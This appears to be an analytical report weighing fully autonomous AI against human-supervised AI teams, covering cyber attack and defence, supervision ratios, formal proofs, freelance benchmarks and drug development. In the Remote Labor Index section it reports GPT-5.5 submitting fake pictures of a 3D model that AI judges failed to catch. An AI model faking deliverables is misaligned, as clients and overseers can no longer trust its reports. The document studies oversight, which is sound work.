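*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents at a university security competition. Teams had 24 hours to solve 17 new puzzles, each hiding a piece of text that proved a team had solved it. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 players, who could consult several AI models through a chat assistant. They also gave the puzzles to four agent programs, ran each program on three of the models available to the players, and allowed up to three attempts per puzzle.

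The strongest agent scored 4,900 points out of 7,700, which would have put it second among the top ten human teams. It ran for about four hours, roughly a fifth of the teams' time, and cost less than $100. Two other combinations of agent and model would have come third and fifth. The agents did especially well on puzzles they could solve by writing and running a program, while people were better at working out what an unfamiliar program does.

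Tang and colleagues found that players often limited the assistant by giving it poor instructions or leaving out details it needed. As the competition went on, many handed it whole puzzles anyway. An agent avoided the players' mistakes by writing its own instructions and choosing its own tools.

But the players were mostly students, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a competition. The agent's time included only the hours it was running, while the players' 24 hours included meals and sleep. The strongest agent was the best of twelve combinations, so a team that had to choose one beforehand might have done worse.

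The agent did even better with some human help. Its developers had it retry the five puzzles it had failed while they watched and gave it hints or missing files. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one puzzle, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer did not have. A person told it to study the program's code instead.

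Tang and colleagues therefore favour having the agent work mostly on its own, with occasional guidance from a person. The evidence is limited, because the developers knew which puzzles had gone wrong and had extra time after the competition. A fourth attempt without help might also have solved one or two of them. Still, the result suggests that the students struggled because of how they used the AI. A better augmented team could run the same agent and step in only when it gets stuck.

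### Most of the attacker's gain comes from having AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It found that AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They could now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used tools that typical attackers already had. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

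The NCSC compared these attackers with people who lacked such tools, so its findings show what AI adds to an attack, and only part of that comes from removing people. A human attacker who picks the targets and then lets agents search them would still have most of the speed and persistence.

Removing the remaining people helps most when an attacker wants many small successes and does not care about mistakes. A criminal who tries 10,000 companies can ignore 9,900 failures, but a spy targeting one ministry may lose everything if a clumsy attempt alerts it. The NCSC says that current agents are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that quieter ones may follow.

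### Why defenders find it harder to let go

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker knows whether a break-in worked, but a defender who blocks a connection may never learn whether it was dangerous, so the defender's software gets no clear sign of success. This may weaken the case for letting AI detect and contain attacks on its own, even though attackers can arrive at any hour.

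Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. A failed attack may leave the attacker no worse off, but a faulty repair can cut off a company's staff or stop its sales. Chismon says that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Martin reports that Chismon thinks some company boards would see little difference between an attack that takes down their computers and a defence that does the same.

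The case for operating without people depends as much on who suffers from mistakes as on how good the AI is. A defender suffers the consequences of every mistake, while a criminal is not harmed by damage to someone else's network. The attacker therefore has less reason to keep people in the loop, even if both sides have equally good AI.

### Seventy-one days to fix PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the fix took so long.

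A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it then. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons written by other people. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, and its few experts had other work. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a way to take over a server 12 days later. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Calif's researchers had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), so people and AI working together had found within 12 days a problem that people had missed for two years. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after the report. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

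People slowed the work in two ways. First, they failed to choose a fix. An AI deciding alone could have chosen one at once, but it would have been choosing whose websites or add-ons to break. The security team has since adopted a less drastic remedy by starting to allow majority decisions. Second, the team was short of people. Since July it had dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that someone on the team reads each one and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

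Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix, and mass activity began soon after its release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Installing the fix promptly could not have stopped the early attempts. Some Japanese banks and European governments took servers offline instead.

Yet few attacks seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. The security specialist Adrian Sanabria wrote the following week that attackers had succeeded against decoy servers, but that he knew of no real breaches. The publicly available attack programs did not appear to work, because the flaws were so hard to exploit.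 Taking people out of the attack would have produced more attempts, but the attackers lacked one that worked.

Installing the fix has been slow for reasons that faster decisions only partly address. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, so their users must upgrade to a newer version, which may break their websites. Sanabria adds that PHP runs inside old routers and storage devices. On 19 November, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which completed a fix from October, so owners who had acted promptly had to install another update.

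The shutdowns also show why automatic containment needs care. Early leaks gave the flaws a danger score of 10, the maximum, but the actual score was 9.2. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that commentators still disagree about whether the response was excessive. If software disconnected a bank whenever such a score appeared online, an enemy could shut down the bank by spreading a rumour.

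### What a faster defender could gain

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that human review now ensures defeat in some cyber operations. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

These figures strengthen the case for quick defence, but they do not show that attackers became faster by removing people. Suppose attackers need 24 hours to turn a newly published fix into a working attack, including two hours for human approval. A company that installs the fix after 14 days is exposed for 13 days. If the attackers skip approval, the company is exposed for two more hours, an increase of less than 1%. A company that installs the fix within 12 hours avoids the attack in both cases.

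The defender's delay is therefore the one worth removing. An augmented team can remove most of it by approving automatic updates in advance and watching for problems. If one update in 200 breaks a shop's website, at a cost of £10,000, automatic installation costs an average of £50 per update. That is worth paying if waiting would add even a one in 10,000 chance of a £1 million break-in, an average cost of £100. At a power station, though, a faulty update might do as much harm as an attack.

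Faster software updates would still leave attackers other ways in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The rest began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords.

Computer Weekly reports that Britain is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, in some cases without human intervention. Chismon thinks it is too early to rely on such systems. The NCSC advises defenders to judge each automated action by how far its effects reach, how serious they are, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can undo the action. These criteria easily allow automatic disconnection of a single laptop, whose owner can be back online in minutes, but not of a hospital.

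## When is the limit the number of people and not their speed?

A security analyst may need only ten seconds to decide whether to disconnect a suspicious laptop. At that rate, one analyst can review 360 laptops an hour. If software flags 10,000 an hour, making each decision a little faster would hardly help, and the company needs either 28 analysts or software that refers fewer laptops to people.

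The *supervision ratio* is the number of AI agents or machines that one person oversees. An augmented team that raises its ratio gets more work from the same staff. An autonomy defector uses no supervisors, so a shortage of them can't limit it, and its lead depends on how high its rivals can raise their ratio.

### How many machines can one person run?

Roboticists met this problem long before AI agents could write software. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can run effectively at once. They estimate it from two times. The *neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to set it going again. The formula is

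machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of instructions from an operator. While the operator instructs one robot, nine others can be working, so one operator can run ten. Robotaxi companies use much the same arithmetic when their remote staff help only the cars that get stuck.

A higher neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly. A more independent robot may also need such elaborate instructions that its operator has less free time than before. And extra robots are useless when there is no work left for them, as a third robot would be if there were only two targets to find.

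Interaction time also tends to grow as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If it rises from one minute to three in the example, the operator can run four robots instead of ten.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed in an experiment that the formula still tends to give too high a number. The paper attributes this to neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. A robot might work for 29 minutes per minute of attention, which would allow thirty robots per person. But if a nervous operator checks each one after nine minutes, the limit is ten. A defector avoids this loss immediately, while an augmented team has to learn how far it can trust its machines.

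Better tools can also raise the ratio of agents to people. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), participants felt comfortable supervising an average of 4.2 out of six AI coding agents, and 5.7 when they had a tool designed for monitoring several agents. Feeling comfortable is different from catching mistakes, but some of the limit evidently came from the interface. With only six agents available, the experiment could not show how many more participants might have supervised with the tool.

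### What the last supervisor costs

If a supervisor costs $60 an hour, an hour of one agent's work costs $60 divided by the number of agents they supervise, plus the price of the AI for that hour.

| Agents per supervisor | If the AI costs $20 an hour | If the AI costs $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $62 |
| 10 | $26 | $8 |
| 30 | $22 | $4 |
| 300 | $20.20 | $2.20 |
| No supervisor | $20 | $2 |

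When the AI costs $20, a team that goes from one agent per person to thirty cuts its costs from $80 to $22. Removing the supervisor as well saves only another $2, or 9%. An augmented team can therefore get nearly all the savings.

When the AI costs $2, removing the supervisor still saves $2, but that is now half the total cost, so a defector with the same budget could run twice as many agents. To stay within 10% of the defector's costs, each person on the team would have to supervise 300 agents, up from 30 when the AI cost $20. As AI gets cheaper, an augmented team has to keep raising the number of agents each person supervises to stay equally competitive.

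Removing the last supervisor matters most where the work is cheap and customers choose by price. If an hour of an agent's work sells for $50, the team makes a profit of $46 and the defector makes $48, which is only slightly more. If competition pushes the price down to $4, the team makes nothing and the defector still makes $2.

The defector also suffers the mistakes a supervisor would have caught. At thirty agents per person, supervision costs $2 per hour of an agent's work, so it covers its cost if it prevents one $1,000 mistake in every 500 of those hours.

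So far the example assumes that a company can hire as many supervisors as it likes. If only ten people understand the work, an augmented team with thirty agents per person can run at most 300 agents, whatever its budget. A defector could run 3,000 for $6,000 an hour. This could be a large advantage in fields such as AI research, where experts are scarce, if there is enough useful work for 3,000 agents and they can do it properly without the experts.

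### Proofs that nobody has to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof left out obvious steps that human readers could fill in. Dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of his argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

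One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them, so the supervision ratio was in the dozens. He gave only occasional instructions about the mathematics, such as which theorem to finish soon. Mathematicians had expected the project to take years.

The result was 13 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it. Nobody needs to read it all, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones and the axioms. A reader only has to check that the proof adds no assumptions and proves the right statement. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

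Checking the statement still matters, because Lean would accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for even values of n alone if the agents had written that statement. But the statement is only a few lines long, however long the proof is, so a person can read it. Ordinary mathematical review is much slower. After Wiles presented his first version in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them found a serious gap.

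The main obstacle to running more agents was coordination, not Peng's attention. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng and others had designed, which kept a map of the statements still to be proved and put each proof in its own file. Removing Peng without providing such a map would not have solved the problem.

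Anthropic later repeated the project without a researcher steering it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original team. The agents had ordinary programming tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. Software checked each command before it ran, and the lead agent received automatic reminders of how much time remained.

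Removing the human was one of several changes that could explain this result. The second team had a newer model and many more agents. It also started with 47 smaller results from the first project and 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, so people had already supplied much of the plan. Peng's occasional instructions probably took up little of the original 11 days.

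His pay would also have been a small part of the cost. The first project produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. These would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting the text the agents read. A researcher paid $300 an hour for 11 eight-hour days would add $26,400, or about a tenth of the total. The rerun used a third as many tokens, which saved far more than removing the researcher could have.

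A larger project needed more people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. For the Lean version, engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

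*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, four of them core. Even with sixty agents, there would be only about two per contributor, though some of the 31 may have spent little time on the project. The project is therefore a weak example of one person supervising many agents, but a good example of how much a small group can produce when nobody has to read the output line by line.

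The agents also could not simply translate earlier mathematicians' published work. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from it, and one published argument had a problem that required a different argument. The final statement is also harder to check than Fermat's, because it covers 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, each of which needs a correct definition. People still have a good deal to judge, but far less than the 43.1 million lines.

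### Work that someone has to judge

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. A program can check a market report's spelling, but it can't easily check whether the report answers the client's question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing such work will keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it will fall much more slowly because checking depends on human time and experience.

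Catalini and colleagues divide work by how the cost of using AI and the cost of checking its output compare with the work's value. Where AI is cheap and people can afford to check it, automation is fairly safe. Early uses of AI, such as chat and short pieces of code, were like this because a person could judge the output in seconds. Where AI is cheap but checking is too expensive, they see a "runaway risk zone", in which firms profit from using work that nobody has verified.

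Suppose a report sells for $100 and costs $2 to produce. One in ten contains an error that does $1,000 of damage, of which the firm pays only $200. For $60 per report, an expert can spend an hour checking it and correct every error. The firm makes $38 per report with the expert and an average of $78 without. But other people bear the remaining $800 of damage from each error, so an unchecked report leaves the world $2 worse off on average.

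This gives the defecting firm a commercial advantage, but part of that advantage comes from other people paying for some of the damage. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $2 on each unchecked report and would have to keep the expert or find a cheaper way to check.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced supervisors to become scarcer. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and firms are handing those simpler jobs to AI. Meanwhile, experts are turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. A second AI used to check the first may miss the same errors. An augmented team's supervision ratio could therefore fall for lack of good supervisors, even as its agents improve.

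The argument is a theoretical model, and its central assumption may be too pessimistic. In the Fermat project, a computer did a kind of checking that used to take experts months. Other fields might be able to automate some of their checking too, though it's hard to imagine a program that could check judgments of taste the way Lean checks proofs.

People can also check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who asks an AI to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and who reviews only the draft. In the paper's model, reviewing a chain of steps takes the same effort however long the chain is, but each added step makes it more likely that something has gone wrong by the end.

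Whether reviewing only the final report saves time depends on how often the AI gets each step right. Suppose there are three steps, each review takes ten minutes, and the AI's own time is ignored. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, reviewing the steps separately takes an average of about 32 minutes, including repeats, while reviewing only the final report takes less than 12. If it gets each step right only half the time, separate reviews take an average of 60 minutes, but the final report needs an average of eight attempts and 80 minutes of review. The single review takes less time once the AI gets each step right more than about 58% of the time.

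Teams may therefore see little benefit from small improvements in AI until it becomes reliable enough for longer chains of steps, at which point their supervision ratio can jump. Demirer and colleagues find some support for their model in records of how people use AI, which show that workers are more likely to leave a step to AI when AI already does adjacent steps.

But the calculation depends on the reviewer being able to tell from the final report that an earlier step went wrong. If the AI fetched last year's sales figures by mistake, the error might not show in a polished draft, and finding it could take longer than checking the data at the start.

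*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes twelve Microsoft researchers who worked in three teams of four and had 100 minutes to produce a research paper, using any of four AI tools. The tools generated material faster than the teams could read and discuss it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI, but recorded no decision about the result in 27 of them. Two teams admitted they had kept going instead of checking, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment.

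A separate AI system received the same research question and wrote a complete draft without help. Nobody had too much to read while it worked, because all the reading was left to whoever received the paper. Nobody scored its draft or the human teams' drafts, so we can't tell from the sprint whether the people improved anything.

Sankaran and Banerjee also note limits in the rest of the evidence. There was no group without AI, the deadline was severe, and busy observers may have missed some decisions. Still, every team complained about having too much to absorb, and none asked for a stronger model. They wanted ways to share their work with one another and to do more of it in sequence. Some of what looks like a shortage of people may therefore be poor organisation.

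### What agents deliver on their own

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, measures how often an AI can complete a paid freelance project by itself. Its 240 projects come from freelancers and include architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, after comparing it with the professional's.

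At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, 13 months after the launch, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of the increase. The July tests added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. They also allowed spending of up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Having one agent criticise another evidently helps and needs no human supervisor.

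AI was much worse at making the final judgment. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and the only way to find out was to open the 3D model itself. A firm with no human supervision that relied on such a judge would have sent the fake pictures to its client.

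The index tests agents alone, so it doesn't show how well a freelancer with the same agent would do. But it allows a rough estimate of what a final check is worth. At a success rate of 41.3%, almost 59 in 100 deliveries are unacceptable. Suppose an hour's check, at $60, catches all of them. Skipping it saves money only if each bad delivery costs the firm less than about $102 in refunds and lost customers. If agents failed only 5% of the time, that break-even cost would rise to $1,200, and many more firms might risk skipping the check.

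Agents also fall short in office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the regular tasks of Epoch AI, a research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch later tested, including those two, met the standard it expects of employees. A draft that is two-thirds right may save a colleague hours, so it is more useful to an augmented team than to a firm with no staff left to finish it.

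An agent that runs a business also has to deal with customers who may try to take advantage of it. In Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with the testing company Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost. Newer models and better tools had mostly stopped the losses by December 2025, but staff could still persuade Claude to consider some very bad deals.

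Those models are now a year old, and Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the shop more than ordinary customers would. But most of the bad deals were easy for a person to recognise. A manager paid $60 an hour and overseeing thirty such shops could spend two minutes an hour on each, enough to review any unusual discounts. That would cost each shop $2 an hour, so a rival with no manager would do better only if it lost less than $2 an hour to customers who talked it into bad deals.

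## What happens when the world itself is slow?

A company where no humans make decisions still has to wait for cells to grow, concrete to set and patients to recover. The company gains less from deciding faster when these waits are longer.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks how much they would speed things up. He observes that an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and lists five factors that may similarly limit the gains from more intelligence.

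| Factor | Amodei's example | What removing human deciders changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Only the pauses between experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator results to choose between theories | Nothing, until someone collects the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead | Nothing |
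| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials | The actor's own approvals, but not those of regulators or customers |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Intrinsic complexity is the least obvious of the five. In a chaotic system, small errors grow. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point twice as accurately makes the forecast useful for only one more day, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds about ten. Deciding more quickly what to do with the forecast does not make it useful for any longer.

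Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and then loosen as AI finds ways around them, except for the physical laws. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that laws and institutions will slow progress more than he thinks. But Amodei is describing what better AI can do, whereas a defector that takes humans out of the loop gains only if its own people were causing some of the delay.

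### From a target to an approved drug

A drug company usually starts with a *target*, such as a protein involved in a disease, and looks for a molecule that acts on it. After testing the molecule in cells and animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to try it in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients and at what dose, and Phase III tests it on a much larger group. The regulator then reviews the results.

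*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* provides the table's durations from Phase I onwards, which are averages for 2011–2020. The duration for earlier work is the median time from a company's first financing to Phase I, taken from *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*. That median is based on only nine companies, whose times varied widely. The decisions come mostly from *Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug development, but the time each one takes is a guess.

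| Stage | Typical duration | What the company decides | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 5.1 years | Which target to pursue and which molecule to develop | 6 months |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Whether to go on to patients, and at what doses | 2 months |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Whether the drug works well enough for a large trial | 4 months |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Whether to apply for approval | 2 months |
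| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Nothing | 0 months |
| Total | 15.6 years | | 14 months |

If the company made all its decisions instantly, it would need 14.4 years instead of 15.6, so development would be about 8% faster. An augmented team could get most of that gain. If AI prepared each decision and the managers met promptly, they might need two months in total instead of 14. The defector would then finish two months earlier, a lead of about 1%. (The people at the regulator also take time to decide, but the company cannot remove them.)

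The guesses could be too low. The gaps between one trial and the next added up to 17 months per drug in 2024, according to *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) by the health data company IQVIA. IQVIA found that they grew to 20 months in 2025. The median time for all clinical development that year was ten years, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). If companies spent all 20 months making decisions, instant decisions would make clinical development 20% faster. But companies also use the gaps to plan the next trial, make more of the drug and sign up hospitals, so the true figure must be well below 20%.

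Finding patients takes much of the remaining time. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that enrolling patients in a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 months in 2024, and that the time depends heavily on how much work the hospitals can take on. An AI with full authority over the company would still need the same patients to volunteer.

A lead of two months can still be valuable. A drug that sells $1 billion a year brings in about $170 million in that time. But the defector could easily lose those months. A failed Phase III trial sets the defector back 3.3 years, so if unsupervised decisions led to failed trials five percentage points more often, the average loss would be two months. If the AI chose better than the managers, the defector would keep the two-month lead and also lose less time to failed trials.

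The choice of drug may therefore matter more than how quickly a company makes it. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of small companies' recent drug programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I, and considers this promising. Development across the industry slowed over the same period. The report compares these programmes with ones that did not use AI, and Phase I results give little evidence of whether a drug works, so the finding is not evidence that autonomy is better than an augmented team.

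### Factories and power stations

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024, about 42 months later. If all other work had stopped for two of those months while managers made decisions, removing the managers would have shortened the project by about 5%. Builders poured the first concrete for the third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia in 2013, and the reactor entered commercial service ten years later. Even if the whole site had spent six months waiting for decisions, eliminating that wait would also have shortened the project by only about 5%.

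Better decisions could have saved far more at Vogtle. The reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction, and workers had to redo some of the electrical work. An AI that spotted such problems early might have cut years from the project, but it could have done so by warning the managers and leaving the decisions to them.

A finished chip factory is slow too, taking roughly three months to process a batch of advanced chips. If engineers need 12 weeks to see the result of a change and one week to decide on the next, they complete four rounds a year. An AI that decided instantly would complete 4.3 rounds. In practice, factories start new batches all the time and test some steps separately, so the gain would probably be smaller.

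### When nobody has the data yet

Some feedback takes years to arrive, however much equipment a company has. To find out whether a cancer drug helps people live five years longer, researchers have to follow patients for at least five years. Drugs against ageing take even longer to test, because ageing takes decades. Researchers can look for an earlier sign that predicts the outcome, such as a change in the blood, but they first need evidence that the sign is reliable, because an AI that acts on a poor sign will make the wrong choice sooner.

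Other events are so rare that even a large study may miss them. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of seeing a single case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 patients. Similarly, a power company that has one serious accident every ten years can simulate accidents, but it has very few real ones to check the simulations against.

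The data may also exist but belong to someone else. A hospital has patient records, a supplier knows its own costs, and a rival knows which of its experiments failed. The defector's AI can offer to buy this information, but so can an augmented team. The defector may even find the hospital's records harder to get if the hospital wants a person to answer for how the company uses them.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

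In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to help choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces the design to Eve, a system for discovering drugs, and describes later laboratories that make new materials, catalysts and proteins.

In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of how much faster such laboratories reach a result. They measured this with an *acceleration factor*, the number of experiments an ordinary method needs to reach a certain result divided by the number the software needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the software takes ten, the factor is six. The median factor across the studies was also six, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher when the laboratory could vary more things at once, such as temperature,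 time and the amount of each ingredient.

Most of these studies compared the software with random choice, which is a weak baseline. In one of the few comparisons with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed ten. That search involved only one variable. In a harder search, 50 expert chemists looked for the conditions that would give the highest yield of a chemical. Their yields were 15% higher than the software's over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

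These gains come from choosing better experiments, so a chemist who approves the software's suggestions will get them too. Removing the chemist saves the time each experiment would wait for approval. A robot that runs one-hour experiments around the clock completes 168 a week. If each experiment needs approval and the chemist works 40 hours a week, the robot completes at most 40, so the autonomous laboratory is more than four times as fast. But the chemist could approve a safe range of temperatures and ingredients on Friday and let the robot work through the weekend. The augmented team would then fall behind only when the software suggested an experiment outside that range.

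Taking humans out of the loop speeds up a process less when its experiments are slower. In 2026 Anthropic had its models design proteins to bind to 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that experts often need weeks to run the specialised design programs, and that laboratory tests still take weeks more. Suppose the design takes 14 days and the tests take 21. An AI that finishes the design in one day cuts the total from 35 days to 22. If an expert then spent half a day checking the designs, the total would be 22.5 days, so removing the expert would shorten the process by only about 2%.

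The startup Capable shortened the physical steps instead. It announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six parts designs drugs. The others include fast chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests in cells and mice. This is the company's own account, and a result in mice is a long way from an approved drug. Blekhman uses the example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* to show that if reading and forming hypotheses take only 5% of a project's time, speeding up those steps alone gains little.

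### More ideas than anyone can test

A survey of 637 American and British scientists suggests that the delay in research is already moving from thinking to testing (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which went into more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about a quarter had a shrinking one.

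Checking an AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Scientific American that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time they save on checking its output, and 46% more than a quarter (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). A computer can check a mathematical proof, but somebody has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check what it does.

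These are the scientists' own estimates. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited them through online panels, where frequent AI users may be more common than in most laboratories. But such users resemble the augmented teams that a defector would have to beat. If a team has 15 ideas and can test ten a month, an autonomous rival with 100 ideas and the same equipment will also test only ten a month. The rival might choose a better ten from its longer list, but the augmented team could ask the same AI for 100 ideas and let it rank them.

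An economic model from Anthropic suggests that physical work limits how much AI can increase scientific output. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and estimated what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work in science. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computer science and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If each discovery always needed the same amount of physical work, output in these three fields could rise at most 2.5 times, so the model probably allows additional thinking to replace some experiments.

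In the same model, the estimated gains from today's AI are about 2 times in computer science and 1.4 times in chemistry. These figures are scenarios rather than measurements. They compare research that makes full use of AI with current research, so they greatly overstate what a defector would gain over an augmented team. But they do suggest looking for a lead in computer science, where people could delay far more of the work than in chemistry.

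Scientists seem to use AI least for physical work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic study, says that gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of the AI sessions studied. An AI classifier sorted the sessions by task. In a test, it picked the right task only 69% of the time, but its results for broad categories were more stable.

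### Can better thinking get round the wait?

A clever enough scientist may need to wait less often. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better reasoning might have saved much of that time.

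Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time. He is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because experiments still take time and some must follow others. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, thinks even this is too cautious. The commenter argues that AI could put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any topic, so nobody can confidently rule out a way round it.

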